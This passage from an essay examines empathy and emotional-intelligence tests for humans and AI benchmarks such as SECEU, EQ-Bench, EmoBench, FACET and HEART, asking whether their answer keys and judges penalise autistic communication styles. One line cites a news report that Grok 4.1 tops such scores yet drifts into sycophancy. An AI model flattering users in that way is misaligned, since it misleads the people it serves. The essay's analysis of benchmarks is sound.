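The same people also watched a 15-minute film of four people socialising, which stopped at intervals for multiple-choice questions about what the characters were thinking or feeling and why they behaved as they did. The autistic group scored lower, with 31.2 out of 45 compared with 35.7 for the non-autistic group, and alexithymia made no significant difference. The study therefore does not support the idea that autistic and non-autistic people do equally well on every such test. Oakley and colleagues concluded that the Eyes Test measures emotion recognition rather than mentalizing in general.

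The study was small, and later results conflict with it. *Alexithymia and Social Cognition in the General Population* reports the reverse pattern. People with more alexithymic traits did worse on the film but not on the Eyes Test, though that sample's Eyes Test scores were unusually unreliable. *No association between alexithymia and emotion recognition or theory of mind* reports a null result in adolescents, many of whom had marked autistic traits. Alexithymia may explain some of the low scores, but the evidence is too mixed to say how many.

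The alexithymia account has limited bearing on AI evaluation. If it is right, researchers have misidentified which people tend to disagree with the answer key, but the key could still be correct or incorrect.

### The argument over validity

Baron-Cohen and colleagues treated the autistic men's low scores as a sign that the test worked, writing that the result "validates it as a useful test" for finding subtle impairments. That reasoning assumes that autistic people have trouble with mentalizing, and other researchers cite Eyes Test scores as evidence of that trouble. Higgins and colleagues object that this is circular. They add that studies don't always find a difference, and that some autistic people find eye contact extremely uncomfortable and might find it unpleasant to take a test made up of pictures of eyes.

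Higgins and colleagues reviewed 1,461 studies that had used the test. They looked for six kinds of evidence that its scores mean what researchers take them to mean, such as whether people get similar scores when they retake it and whether the scores agree with those from related tests. They found none of the six in 63% of the studies. The evidence in the other studies was often poor. They recommend that researchers and clinicians stop using the test.

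Murphy and Hall replied in *How a strong measurement validity review can go astray* (2024) that the review had confused poor reporting with poor validity, and that existing evidence generally supports the test as a measure of emotion recognition. Their first point is fair, because a test doesn't become invalid when researchers fail to check it. Higgins and colleagues answered in *Why most research based on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes* (2024) that they had also relied on evidence about the scores themselves, and they stood by their recommendation.

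Higgins, Savalei and colleagues have since added more evidence of that kind in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties* (2025). They used nine existing datasets, each with between 558 and 9,267 people, to test two theoretical models of how answers to the items should be related. Neither model fitted any of the datasets well. The items were acceptably consistent with one another in six of the nine, but it is hard to say what they were measuring. Murphy and Hall's more modest claim, that the test measures emotion recognition, agrees with Oakley's conclusion and may still be right. But a test of emotion recognition also needs correct answers, and the Eyes Test's answers came from a vote.

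### Questionnaires about one's own empathy

The Empathy Quotient, which Baron-Cohen and Wheelwright published in 2004, is the most cited empathy questionnaire. People rate how much they agree with statements about themselves and receive a score from 0 to 80. One statement is "I can pick up quickly if someone says one thing but means another". This can reasonably count as cognitive empathy, since anyone dealing with people who speak indirectly needs the skill. But it is much less useful among people who say what they mean, and the questionnaire cannot account for whom the person usually talks to.

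Another statement is about often being told that one goes too far in "driving my point home" in a discussion. *Empathy Measurement in Autism*, by Harrison, Ireland and colleagues, singles it out for its figurative language. Agreeing with the statement lowers a person's empathy score, although it describes how someone argues and how others complain about it. Someone could argue relentlessly while knowing exactly how the other person feels. And if non-autistic people tend to hear directness as rudeness, an autistic person who answers truthfully will report more complaints.

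*Empathy Measurement in Autistic and Non-autistic Adults* (Harrison, Brownlow and colleagues, 2020) reviews 19 empathy questionnaires, including ten versions of the Empathy Quotient. It estimates that 40% of the items in the original version contain non-literal phrases such as "pick up", compared with 43% in the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, the other leading questionnaire. An autistic person who finds such phrases confusing may be less likely to agree with those items, and so may score lower for reasons unrelated to empathy.

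Whether this happens is a question of measurement invariance, which means that a test measures the same thing in the same way in different groups. Suppose an autistic woman and a non-autistic woman are equally good at noticing when a colleague is upset. If the questionnaire has measurement invariance, they should tend to give the same answers to items about noticing. If the autistic woman gives lower answers because she takes the wording more literally, we can learn little about their empathy by comparing their totals.

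Researchers had used only five of the 19 questionnaires with autistic adults. Harrison and colleagues found no tests of measurement invariance with autistic people for any of them, and no studies of whether autistic people understood the items as the designers intended. They couldn't recommend any questionnaire for use with autistic or non-autistic people without further research. The bias they describe is plausible but unproven, because nobody had measured how much the figurative phrases change autistic people's scores.

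They also found that Empathy Quotient scores correlated only weakly with Eyes Test scores (0.10 to 0.29), and they treated this as evidence against the questionnaire. Given the doubts about the Eyes Test, it is hard to say whether the questionnaire or the Eyes Test is at fault. Harrison and colleagues show that the stakes are high for people who take these tests, since some autistic adults have reported that clinicians refused to diagnose them with autism solely because they showed empathy.

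In *Are people with autism really less empathetic?*, Lisa Krijnen describes more recent work at Leiden University that asks autistic people how they interpret statements from empathy questionnaires. When asked whether they could predict how someone else feels, they wondered whether anyone can really know that, whether the other person was a friend or a stranger, and what was going on in that person's life. Krijnen thinks someone who reasons like this may well say no, which the questionnaire counts as low empathy. The more confident answer scores higher, though it may be less accurate.

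Some of the people she spoke to described compassion so intense that it overwhelmed them. Others said they needed time to take in what someone had told them and decide how to respond, so they might not put an arm around the person straight away. If a questionnaire asks whether other people consider them insensitive, they may have to say yes. Krijnen also reports that autistic people often say they listen better when they look away from the speaker, which many non-autistic people take as a sign of inattention.

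Interviews like these can show how an item might mislead, but not how much it lowers an average autistic person's score. Non-autistic people may find the same questions vague, so it would help to interview them too. Many of Krijnen's participants wanted empathy tests to focus on inner experience. She and her colleagues are working with autistic people on a questionnaire that doesn't rely on a neurotypical perspective. Scoring inner experience would avoid penalising unusual behaviour, but it could put people with alexithymia at a disadvantage.

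### Do the findings on theory of mind hold up?

Gernsbacher and Yergeau criticize the whole body of research behind the claim that autistic people lack a theory of mind. The early evidence came largely from false-belief tasks. In the best-known one, a child watches a puppet, Sally, put a marble in a basket and leave. Another puppet then moves the marble to a box, and the child is asked where Sally will look for it. The story determines what Sally knows, so the correct answer doesn't depend on a vote, as it does in the Eyes Test.

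They object that the task also measures language. Vocabulary can account for nearly three quarters of the variation in scores, and in studies comparing autistic and non-autistic children, it predicted performance better than autism did. Deaf children, blind children and children with specific language impairment also fail more often than other children. Many autistic people pass, which is hard to reconcile with Baron-Cohen's repeated claim that "mindblindness" is universal in autism.

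They also argue that the most influential results do not replicate. In one early experiment, children arranged four pictures into a story. When the story depended on what a character believed, autistic children scored 1.71 standard deviations lower than other children, a very large difference for psychology. When four other teams repeated the experiment, the combined difference was 0.04 standard deviations.

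A second case is the Strange Stories task, in which people hear about a lie, a joke or a misunderstanding and explain why a character said what they said. The original studies found a difference of about 1.70 standard deviations, and more than a dozen replications found an average of 0.23. The replications are better evidence of a small difference than of no difference. Gernsbacher and Yergeau treat them as a failure to find any difference because their 99.9% confidence interval, which runs from a deficit of 0.48 to an advantage of 0.02, includes zero. That interval is unusually strict. The conventional 95% interval, calculated from the same figures, would run from a deficit of about 0.38 to one of about 0.08, which excludes zero.

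Gernsbacher and Yergeau's other main argument is that scores on the different tests correlate poorly with one another. Across 27 samples, the average correlation between the Strange Stories and the Eyes Test was only 0.09, so a person's score on one barely predicts their score on the other. They also list many studies in which scores did not predict autistic traits, empathy or everyday social skills. If these tests all measured one ability that people use in social life, their scores should be related to one another and to how people get on with others.

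This is the most damaging part of their case, but it also weakens the conclusion some people draw from it, that autistic and non-autistic people are equally good at mentalizing. If a test doesn't measure mentalizing, equal scores on it are no evidence of equal ability. Gernsbacher and Yergeau partly avoid this problem by citing studies that used other methods, such as watching whether autistic preschoolers help an adult who is trying to do something. These studies suggest that autistic people of all ages understand what others intend. But understanding that someone is reaching for a cup is easier than understanding why a remark hurt them, so the studies don't rule out difficulty with the second.

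A blog post, *Is there really no Theory of Mind deficit in autism?*, replies that few people now claim autistic people have no theory of mind at all. The more common claim is that they have some difficulty recognising emotions and taking another person's perspective. Baron-Cohen himself sometimes wrote of "degrees" of mindblindness. Gernsbacher and Yergeau's evidence rules out a total and universal lack of theory of mind, but not a modest average difference.

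### The differences that remain

Some evidence of a modest difference comes from the critics themselves. Harrison and colleagues doubt the questionnaires but report that autistic people tend to score lower on them, mainly on cognitive empathy and mostly by small amounts. *Challenging Empathic Deficit Models of Autism Through Responses to Serious Literature* (Chapple, Davis and colleagues, 2022) cites studies in which autistic people were less accurate at inferring emotions from still and moving faces and did worse on several tests of mentalizing.

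Chapple and colleagues argue that such tests favour people who make quick assumptions from little information and penalise those who weigh up several possibilities. In their study, eight autistic and seven non-autistic adults read *Of Mice and Men* over six days, kept a diary about it and then did some creative writing. The autistic readers showed no deficit in empathy and often understood the characters in greater depth. Because the study was qualitative and had only 15 participants, it can show that some autistic people excel when they have time and context, but not that the average difference disappears. Speed can't be the whole explanation, because Oakley's participants had unlimited time for each photograph in the Eyes Test.

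An answer key based on majority judgment can't explain every difference between autistic and non-autistic people's scores. In the experiment with filmed conversations described earlier, the speakers supplied the correct answers, and autistic viewers were still less accurate. But Gernsbacher and Yergeau cite a study in which autistic and non-autistic adults were equally good at inferring the thoughts and feelings of someone they had just talked to. Such results are more informative than Eyes Test scores because the correct answers come from the person whose thoughts and feelings are being inferred.

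*Judging meaning* offers a different interpretation of the remaining difference. In a set of tests that covered grammar, inferences from stories, awkward dialogues and animated shapes, autistic adults differed from non-autistic adults in making "normative judgements" about communication. Most of the group differences were subtle. Performance on all the tests was correlated, so the researchers doubt that they had found a specific problem with theory of mind. If this interpretation is right, a test of which reply is normal may detect the difference more readily than a test of what a particular person meant.

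For affective empathy, however, Harrison and colleagues report that studies have typically found autistic and non-autistic adults to be similar. In one study they describe, autistic adults scored lower on taking other people's perspectives but about the same on concern for others. Another also found no difference in concern, but the autistic adults scored higher on personal distress, which is how upset they become at other people's troubles. The questionnaire's designers count this as affective empathy, though being upset by someone's trouble isn't the same as caring about them. These results come from the same questionnaires whose validity Harrison and colleagues question, so they are no more secure than the findings on cognitive empathy, but they don't support the belief that autistic people care less about others.

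## Benchmarks with an answer key

Several emotional intelligence benchmarks for AI score answers against a fixed key, much as the Eyes Test does. Depending on the benchmark, the key comes from the average of a crowd's answers, one author's judgement, a few annotators' preferences or a psychological theory. The kind of question matters as much as the source of the key, because the majority's view is good evidence of what most people would feel but a weaker guide to the "best" thing to say to a particular person.

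### The average as the right answer

*Emotional Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Situational Evaluation of Complex Emotional Understanding (SECEU). It has 40 short stories, each followed by four plausible emotions, and the person or model taking it divides ten points among the four according to how strongly the character would feel them. In one story, a model aeroplane falls from the sky a minute after take-off, and its builder then finds a part that she could improve. The answer key is 3.56 points for "expectant", 3.09 for "excited", 1.78 for "joyful" and 1.57 for "frustrated".

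These figures are the average answers of 541 university students in China, aged 17 to 30. The students were free to answer by their own understanding of the stories, with no answer counting as correct or incorrect. Wang and colleagues then scored each student, and later each model, by the distance between their answer (a) and the average (k):

distance = √[(a₁ − k₁)² + (a₂ − k₂)² + (a₃ − k₃)² + (a₄ − k₄)²]

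A test-taker's score is the average distance over the 40 stories, so a lower score is better. The students averaged 2.79, with a standard deviation of 0.82. To get a figure that looks like an IQ, the researchers used this conversion:

EQ = 100 + 15 × (2.79 − score) / 0.82

OpenAI's GPT-4 reached an EQ of 117 in 2023, ahead of 89% of the students.

Averaging pulls the answer key toward the majority's answer, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 100 people read about a woman whose friend has cancelled dinner by text, and divide ten points between "hurt" and "confused". Ninety-five of them give 7 points to "hurt" and 3 to "confused", and the other five do the reverse. The averaged key is 6.8 for "hurt" and 3.2 for "confused". The majority's answer lies 0.28 from the key (the square root of 0.2² + 0.2²) and the minority's lies 5.37 from it (the square root of 3.8² + 3.8²), although everyone's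 answer matches the rest of their group exactly. If every story produced these distances, the SECEU conversion would give the 95 an EQ of 146 and the five an EQ of 53.

Including the five in the sample hardly helps them. Without them, the key would be 7 to 3, and their answer would be 5.66 away from it instead of 5.37. To make a real difference, the researchers would have to give the answers from the five extra weight or keep a separate key for them.

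Whether the five are wrong depends on the woman in the story. If we know only that she is one of the 100, the majority's answer is more likely to be right, and a model that gives it has learned something useful. But the answer key is still wrong about her if she is one of the five.

The SECEU formula also favours people who spread their points, an effect that has nothing to do with minorities. Someone who ignored the aeroplane story and gave each emotion 2.5 points would be only 1.69 from the key. The same answer would be 1.12 away on another published item, about a woman with a cancer that doctors probably can't cure. The students' average distance was at least 2.19 on every item. But someone who gave all ten points to "desperate", the students' top choice for the woman with cancer, would be 7.56 away. So a group that tended to give decisive answers would get worse scores even if its members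 understood the stories just as well. We can't tell from Wang and colleagues' data whether autistic people tend to answer this way.

### One author's reading

In *EQ-Bench* (2023), Paech argued that an answer key based on a crowd's average limits how much understanding a test can detect. He noted that Curie, an early and fairly weak OpenAI model, had scored above the human average on SECEU. For his own benchmark, a predecessor of EQ-Bench 3, he chose the reference answers himself. The survey *Humanizing LLMs* (2025) describes them as "expert-chosen", but Paech left consulting experts to future work.

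The benchmark has 60 questions about dialogues that GPT-4 wrote, all of them scenes of conflict or tension. In one, Cecilia tells an art critic named Brandon that his words can shatter lives. He replies that anyone who can't handle criticism is in the wrong industry, and she accuses him of dissecting art like a corpse. The model rates how offended, empathetic, confident and dismissive Brandon feels at the end, each from 0 to 10. A program scales the four ratings so that they add up to 10 and compares them with the key:

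score = 10 − (|a₁ − k₁| + |a₂ − k₂| + |a₃ − k₃| + |a₄ − k₄|)

In Paech's worked example, the answer key is 1 for offended, 0 for empathetic, 4 for confident and 5 for dismissive. The model's ratings are 6, 0, 7 and 7, which become 3, 0, 3.5 and 3.5 when scaled to total 10. These differ from the key by a total of 4, and subtracting that from 10 gives a score of 6.

Brandon is blunt, and Paech took him to be mostly dismissive. Suppose another reader thinks he is sincerely explaining what a critic's job is, and answers 1, 0, 7 and 2. That reader would score 4. Paech's interpretation is reasonable and probably more common, but Brandon is fictional, so nobody can ask him whether it is right. Paech acknowledged that the questions have no objectively correct answers.

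Across the models he tested, EQ-Bench scores correlated at 0.97 with scores on MMLU, a large exam covering many academic subjects. This counts in favour of his key, because more capable models would be unlikely to match his answers more closely if those answers were merely eccentric. But they may match because they are better at identifying the conventional interpretation of a scene, which could still be wrong about people who communicate unconventionally.

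The choice of key and format can greatly affect a model's standing. The open model Oasst had an above-average EQ of 107 on SECEU but scored 7.69 on EQ-Bench, where random answers earn about 0 and perfect agreement with Paech earns 100. GPT-4 led the first EQ-Bench table in 2023 with 62.5. Paech had no human scores for comparison because he lacked the resources to test people.

### When the story settles the answer

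Some questions about feelings leave less room for a majority norm. *EmoBench* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2024) has 400 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese, half of them about what people feel and why. In one, Susan gets a job offer after many rejections and starts to cry. Her mother walks in, sees her crying and runs to hug her. Models tended to answer that the mother feels delight, but she hasn't heard about the job, so nervousness makes more sense. A model's score is the percentage of questions on which it picks both the right emotion and the right cause.

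As with Sally and her marble, the answer depends mostly on who knows what. EmoBench also has questions about faux pas, tactless remarks or acts that unintentionally cause harm. In the original test, which Baron-Cohen and others published in 1999, people have to notice that somebody has committed one. That requires knowing what counts as tactless, which could vary between groups. In EmoBench, Sabour and colleagues instead ask what the people involved feel. Someone who criticises a painting without knowing that their brother made it may feel disgust at the painting, but has no reason yet to feel embarrassed.

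In 2024, GPT-4 answered 50% of the English perspective-taking questions correctly, compared with 60% of all the questions about feelings. The perspective-taking questions cover false beliefs and strange stories as well as faux pas, so the 50% is not a score for faux pas alone. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites other research in which models had particular trouble with faux pas and indirect speech. These benchmarks are all text, so they leave out picture tests such as the Eyes Test. A model that can process images could take that test, but a high score would mean that its answers matched those of a British sample from 2001, or that it had memorised the answer key, which has been in print since then.

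Lv and colleagues provide more recent scores from FACET, their benchmark of 480 items written by experts. They tested nine models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini had the highest English average on the questions with an answer key, at 57%. On questions about hidden emotions, no model scored above 38% in English.

In one of the hidden-emotion items, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal "immature", offers no specific suggestions and dwells only on his own seniority. The junior colleague asks, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" The correct label is "aversion/dissatisfaction", and most models chose "grievance". Annoyance is a fair guess given how the senior colleague has behaved, but the junior colleague may also want suggestions, since he has received none. De Marchena and colleagues reported that non-autistic people often hear a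 challenge in questions that autistic people consider polite. A model that learned from many such items might look for hostility in an autistic user's sincere request for detail. That is an inference from a single item, and FACET's scores don't show whether any model does this.

### Choosing the best response

The other half of EmoBench consists of dilemmas in which the model chooses the most effective thing to do or say. Four annotators each divided one point among the options in steps of 0.25. An annotator who found two options plausible but preferred the first could give them 0.75 and 0.25. Sabour and colleagues averaged the points, and the option with the highest average became the answer. A model's score is again the percentage it gets right.

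In one example, Robert has an old T-shirt that he wants to throw out. His friend Andrew borrows it for a party and loses it. Robert can express forgiveness and understanding, ask for a replacement, say that it's okay because the shirt had no value to him, or decide never to lend Andrew anything again. The correct answer is to say that the shirt had no value, which is sensible because it removes Andrew's reason to feel guilty. This answer is a plain statement of fact, and it is preferred to the option that sounds most like conventional empathy, so not every answer key of this kind favours soothing language.

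Another item does penalise a plain, sincere reply. Peter's best friend jokes that Peter is the reason their group keeps losing at video games. Models tended to choose "I'm sorry. I'll try to improve my skills so we can win." Sabour and colleagues counted this as a mistake because they thought gentle humour suited a friend's teasing better. Many people would agree, but someone who finds irony hard to follow, or just doesn't enjoy banter, might prefer the apology, and a best friend would probably know that. The item has no information about what Peter or his friend is like, so the key has to be based on how friends usually behave.

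The four annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Sabour and colleagues took this to mean that most questions have an objectively correct answer. However, all four annotators co-wrote the paper, and two of them had already written or revised the question they were judging. They also kept to situations that all of them had experienced. Close agreement within such a group is good evidence that its members share a norm, but weak evidence about people outside it.

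The human comparison has a similar problem. Sabour and colleagues recruited 48 people, who first had to answer six EmoBench questions correctly. This requirement would probably have excluded anyone who often disagreed with the key. The paper reports that GPT-4 fell short of the average human, but that average came from people who had already shown they could give the expected answers.

*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports how six models, including ChatGPT-o1, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored on five tests that psychologists designed for people. The models, tested in December 2024 and January 2025, averaged 81%, while people in the original studies averaged 56%.

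| Test | What the test-taker chooses | Source of the key | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | What a character most likely feels, or what caused it | Theory of how situations produce emotions | 78% | 60% |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test (Blends) | The two emotions a character felt | Theory and earlier data on the signs of each emotion | 85% | 67% |
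| Situational Test of Emotion Management | The most effective action for a character | Experts | 78% | 52% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, regulation | Two thoughts they would have | Lists of helpful and harmful coping strategies | 86% | 56% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, management | What they would do about another person's emotion | Conflict-management theory | 75% | 45% |

The first two tests are about what someone feels. In one item, a person reaches a goal through their own actions, and the theory behind the answer key identifies the feeling as pride. The other three tests are about the right response, and people did worse on all of them. The tests differ in format, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but the low human scores make it hard to call these keys majority norms. They represent what psychologists recommend, and most people often choose something else.

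The regulation test is an extreme case. In one item, your boss complains that you neglected other projects while you finished an important one. You choose two of four thoughts, and each helpful one earns half a point. The thoughts classed as helpful are that bosses are never fully satisfied and that the client was very pleased. Those classed as harmful are that you should have been better organised and that your boss is always unfair. Choosing at random would earn 50% on average, and people averaged 56%. The question is what you would think, so people who would blame themselves lose points for answering honestly. The scoring also doesn't account for whether a thought is true. If you really should have been better organised, recognising that would help you next time, even though the test classes the thought as harmful.

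In the management test, each of five strategies, including accommodation, avoidance and competition, is correct in four of the 20 items, so a model can't do well simply by being agreeable. But one item describes a colleague who has just lost his job and is crying, and the options include listening until he calms down, telling him over coffee that he has every right to be sad, and starting to plan the transfer of his projects. The item gives no information about which of these he would want. Theory can supply a sensible default for a stranger, but this is a colleague with whom you "get along very well".

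On FACET's questions about what is socially appropriate, the nine models scored between 57% and 69% in English. Lv and colleagues suggest that these questions rest on "globally recognized social norms". Their evidence is that the gaps between models' English and Chinese scores on these questions didn't correlate with their overall gaps. This comparison across nine models doesn't establish that people everywhere share the norms, let alone that autistic and non-autistic people in the same country do.

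### Keys written by models

Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of the five tests and decide the correct answers. They then gave the original and new versions to 467 people. The two versions were about equally difficult on average, but differed greatly on some tests. On a short version of the emotion management test, people scored 69% with the original and 93% with ChatGPT's items. On the test of blended emotions, they scored 68% with the original and only 47% with ChatGPT's version, which included several items where few people chose the answer ChatGPT had marked correct. We can't tell from these percentages whether such items were hard or ChatGPT's answers were wrong.

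Developers can also train models on such items. Sreedar, Pillay and Patade (2026), in *From Emotion Classification to Emotional Reasoning*, used a model to write therapy-style conversations and turn them into more than 3,000 EmoBench-style questions with answers and explanations. They then trained several small models on these questions. One of the models, Mistral 7B, improved from 10.5% to 20.5% on EmoBench's questions about feelings and from 40.5% to 60.0% on its questions about the best response. Such training can make a norm in the answer key part of how a model behaves, although a model that chooses a certain reply from a list won't necessarily write one like it. In FACET, GPT-5 had the second-best English average on the keyed questions but came eighth of nine when evaluators compared the models' conversations.

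Sreedar and colleagues describe one kind of EmoBench-style question as choosing supportive responses that "validate feelings", which means telling people that their feelings are understandable. In the settings for their invented patients, they label problem-solving "overfixing" and pair bluntness with criticism. The other styles, such as sarcasm and people-pleasing, are mostly unflattering too, as one might expect of characters in therapy, so the researchers didn't single out directness. But no setting describes someone who is both direct and kind. A model trained on these conversations would have few chances to learn that such people exist, though the researchers did not test whether the training made models worse at understanding direct people.

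### Who set the keys

None of the papers on SECEU, the first EQ-Bench, EmoBench and the five human tests reports the neurotype of the people behind its answer key. Wang and colleagues give the sex and age of their 541 students, but not their neurotype. They mention autism only as an example of a disorder related to emotional intelligence, for which they consider theory-of-mind tasks a suitable diagnostic tool. Paech doesn't report his own neurotype. Sabour and colleagues don't report their annotators' neurotype, and they give only gender and age for the 48 people in their human comparison.

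Schlegel and colleagues come closest to addressing neurotype, stating that they did not measure past or current clinical diagnoses among the people who took the original and ChatGPT-written tests. But a separate group of experts set the original answer keys, and the paper doesn't report their neurotype. Schlegel and colleagues also warn that answers considered correct in a Western context may be inappropriate in other cultures. The same caution could apply to neurotype, but they don't discuss this.

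SECEU therefore reflects majority norms by design, but these papers don't show whether any of the keys marks autistic people's answers as wrong. SECEU would be the easiest to check, because Wang and colleagues have published all 40 stories with their average scores. Researchers could give the stories to a large group of autistic adults and calculate how far the group's average lies from the key. They would need to compare averages as well as individual scores, because if autistic people's answers varied more, their individual distances from the key would be larger even if their average matched it. They would also need a comparison group of non-autistic adults of the same age and culture, since middle-aged Britons might well disagree with Chinese students about the aeroplane story regardless of neurotype.

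## Benchmarks that rate how empathic a reply sounds

Benchmarks of open conversation use a human or machine judge, because two good replies may share few words and so can't be checked against an answer key. The judge scores each reply against a rubric or picks the better of two replies to the same person. Most of these judges are reading about someone else's troubles when they decide how empathic a reply sounds.

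### From a dialogue to a leaderboard

*HEART* (2026), a benchmark from the company Hippocratic AI and three American universities, compares people and models on the same conversations. It draws on ESConv, a collection of about 1,300 English dialogues in which one crowdworker describes a real or plausible problem and another, briefly trained in counselling skills, offers support. The researchers cut dialogues off at 280 points where the person seeking support reveals distress or asks for help. They made 20 more items by having a language model rewrite the seeker's messages to be angry or resistant.

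Three people and 16 models then wrote the next message for each of the 300 dialogues, in one to three sentences. The people were told to use a natural, speech-like tone, while the models were told to act as a supportive listener and acknowledge feelings.

Judges compared the replies in anonymous pairs. Five human raters, from a pool of 15, judged each pair without seeing a rubric. Their only instruction was to choose the message that best continued the conversation "in a natural and empathic way". One caption says the raters used the rubric, but the main text repeatedly says they did not. The LLM judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had the rubric and used it to pick a winner, rate how decisive the win was, and pick the better reply on each of five dimensions.

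A statistical model then turns the wins and losses into a ranking. It gives each competitor i a strength θᵢ, chosen so that this formula fits the results as well as possible:

chance that i beats j = exp(θᵢ) / [exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ)]

Elo score of i = 1500 + 400 × (θᵢ − average θ) / ln 10

On this scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons. GPT-5 came first with 1612, just ahead of Hippocratic AI's own model, Polaris 4.0, with 1604. The best of the three human replies to each dialogue scored 1510. When human raters compared a model's reply with a person's, they chose the model's 46.8% of the time and the person's 35.8%. The rest were ties.

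GPT-5 did poorly, by contrast, in the dialogues that Lv and colleagues tested, and they complained of its "solution-output mode". When a woman wrote that her husband had come home late for their anniversary dinner without a gift, GPT-5 briefly validated her feelings, then gave her communication frameworks and a list of options. The three-sentence replies in *HEART* left little room for such a list, and *HEART* also told the models to acknowledge feelings. That may explain much of the difference between the two rankings. If so, a model's place on such a leaderboard depends heavily on how it is instructed to reply.

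### What HEART rewards

The first of the five dimensions, human alignment, is whether a reply would "sound like something a thoughtful human might say in this situation". The definition doesn't specify what kind of person that human is. It also mentions tone, phrasing and conversational flow, so the criterion is almost entirely about manner. Other benchmarks have similar criteria. For example, *AEQ-Bench* (2026) rates how natural and human-like a reply is.

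Empathic responsiveness measures whether the supporter manages to "acknowledge and validate the seeker's feelings, convey understanding, and avoid judgment or minimization". This definition includes both understanding and a particular way of showing it, so a reply that shows understanding without validating anything meets only part of it. The other three dimensions allow more plain speech. Attunement means picking up the details and emotional signals of the situation, which the rubric contrasts with generic reassurance. Resonance means moving the conversation forward, for instance with a relevant question or a concrete next step. Task-following covers safety, staying in role and addressing what the person wants.

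The rubric also gives judges example replies. A high-scoring example for human alignment begins, "I hear you, and it sounds like you're feeling really stuck". A low-scoring example for resonance tells a student that everyone feels stressed about school and that they should work harder. Most examples contrast a warm, considerate reply with a dismissive one, so they give judges little guidance on scoring a reply that is plain and considerate.

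Across 1,125 comparisons, LLM judges agreed with human raters 78.7% of the time, almost as often as human raters agreed with one another (79.5%). Pairs of LLM judges agreed more often, 85.9% of the time on average. Agreement between human raters and LLM judges fell to 61.3% on ambiguous comparisons, where the human raters had no clear consensus and the judges' scores were mixed, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

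When the judges disagreed with people, they were more likely to favour warm replies that had nothing to do with the dialogue, such as "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way. That sounds really tough." This preference can't have come directly from the human majority, because the judges were disagreeing with it. The rubric may have encouraged it, or the judges may have learned it in training. The experiment can't show which, because only the judges saw the rubric. Either way, a benchmark scored by models may favour a soothing manner more than the people whose opinions it is supposed to approximate do.

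The researchers also labelled each reply with the support strategies it used, from a list of 15. Models relied heavily on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement. The gap in frequency between the most and least common strategies was 60 percentage points for people and 80 for the GPT and Claude models. With angry seekers, people more often named the tension or set a boundary, while models tended to keep reassuring. Some of this narrowness is probably due to the instruction to acknowledge feelings, and 12 human writers would be expected to vary. *HEART* suggests that models sound more empathic partly because they avoid the "hesitations, bluntness, or emotional fatigue" of human replies. It didn't test this, but if it is right, raters marked people down for bluntness whether or not the writer had understood the seeker.

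*HEART* acknowledges that its conversations are mostly in English and fall within "Western norms of emotional expression and support". It says future versions should cover other cultures to avoid "reifying a narrow linguistic standard of empathy", or mistaking one convention for empathy itself. It doesn't extend this warning to neurotype, report the raters' neurotype or break down its results by type of user. It also states clearly that it measures how empathic a reply sounds to evaluators, not how supported anyone felt.

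### EPITOME and EQ-Bench 3

Researchers were scoring empathy from text alone before today's chatbots existed. *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPITOME to analyse how people reply to one another on support forums. Eight trained crowdworkers labelled 10,143 pairs of posts and replies, giving each reply a separate score of 0, 1 or 2 for emotional reactions, interpretations and explorations.

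The paper illustrates the levels with replies to someone who is about to have an anxiety attack. "Everything will be fine" is a weak emotional reaction, and "I feel really sad for you" is a strong one. "I understand how you feel" is a weak interpretation, while "This must be terrifying" is strong because it names the feeling. "What happened?" is a weak exploration, and "Are you feeling alone right now?" is a strong one. Replies that only give advice (such as "Try talking to friends"), only give facts, or are abusive score 0 on all three. Sharma and colleagues took this rule from scales used in psychology and therapy.

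They also showed that feedback based on EPITOME can help writers raise their scores. Three people who received it raised their average total from 0.8 to 3.0 out of 6. After such feedback, one writer changed "Days end, tomorrow is a fresh start" to "I'm sorry that today sucks, but tomorrow is a fresh start." The new version is kinder and acknowledges the other person's day, but it shows no more knowledge of that person than the first.

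Paech's *EQ-Bench 3* gives models more opportunity to show what they have understood. Its 45 scenarios, most of them three turns long, are a mix of roleplays and analysis tasks. In the roleplays, the model has to describe what it and the other people are thinking and feeling before it gives its final response, so the judge has some evidence of understanding besides the reply's tone. The judge compares models on eight criteria, including "appropriate validation and/or challenge for the scene", so a model can score well by disagreeing with someone. The public leaderboard shows how warm and humanlike each model is, but neither trait counts toward the Elo score.

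People who reuse the test don't always do the same. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists warmth and humanlike interaction among seven scored dimensions. Scores can also depend heavily on the judge. One version of the paper's trained model scored 59.6 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge and 37.7 with GPT-5.5, although the paper's method came first under every judge tested. *EQ-Bench 3* warns that a single LLM judge may be biased.

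Companies use these scores. xAI cited Grok 4.1's top places on EQ-Bench 3 when it released the model, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*.

### Two replies to one message

An invented example shows how the criteria differ. A man writes that his landlord is selling the flat, he has to leave by the 30th, the four places he phoned are all taken, and he can't think straight.

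The warm reply is, "I'm so sorry. That sounds incredibly stressful, and it makes complete sense that you can't think straight." The practical reply is, "You may have longer than the 30th, depending on the notice. Paste it here and I'll check the date, then we can plan which places to phone next." The practical reply names no feeling, but its writer has noticed that the deadline is causing the panic and offers to take over the planning he can't manage.

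The table gives a plausible result for each criterion, but nobody has run these replies through the benchmarks. Another reader might classify some of the criteria differently.

| Scheme | Criterion | What it mainly rewards | Which reply does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPITOME | Emotional reactions | Manner | Warm, 2 to 0 |
| | Interpretations | Understanding, if the reply puts it into words | Warm, 2 to 0 |
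| | Explorations | Trying to understand, through questions about feelings and experiences | Neither, 0 to 0 |
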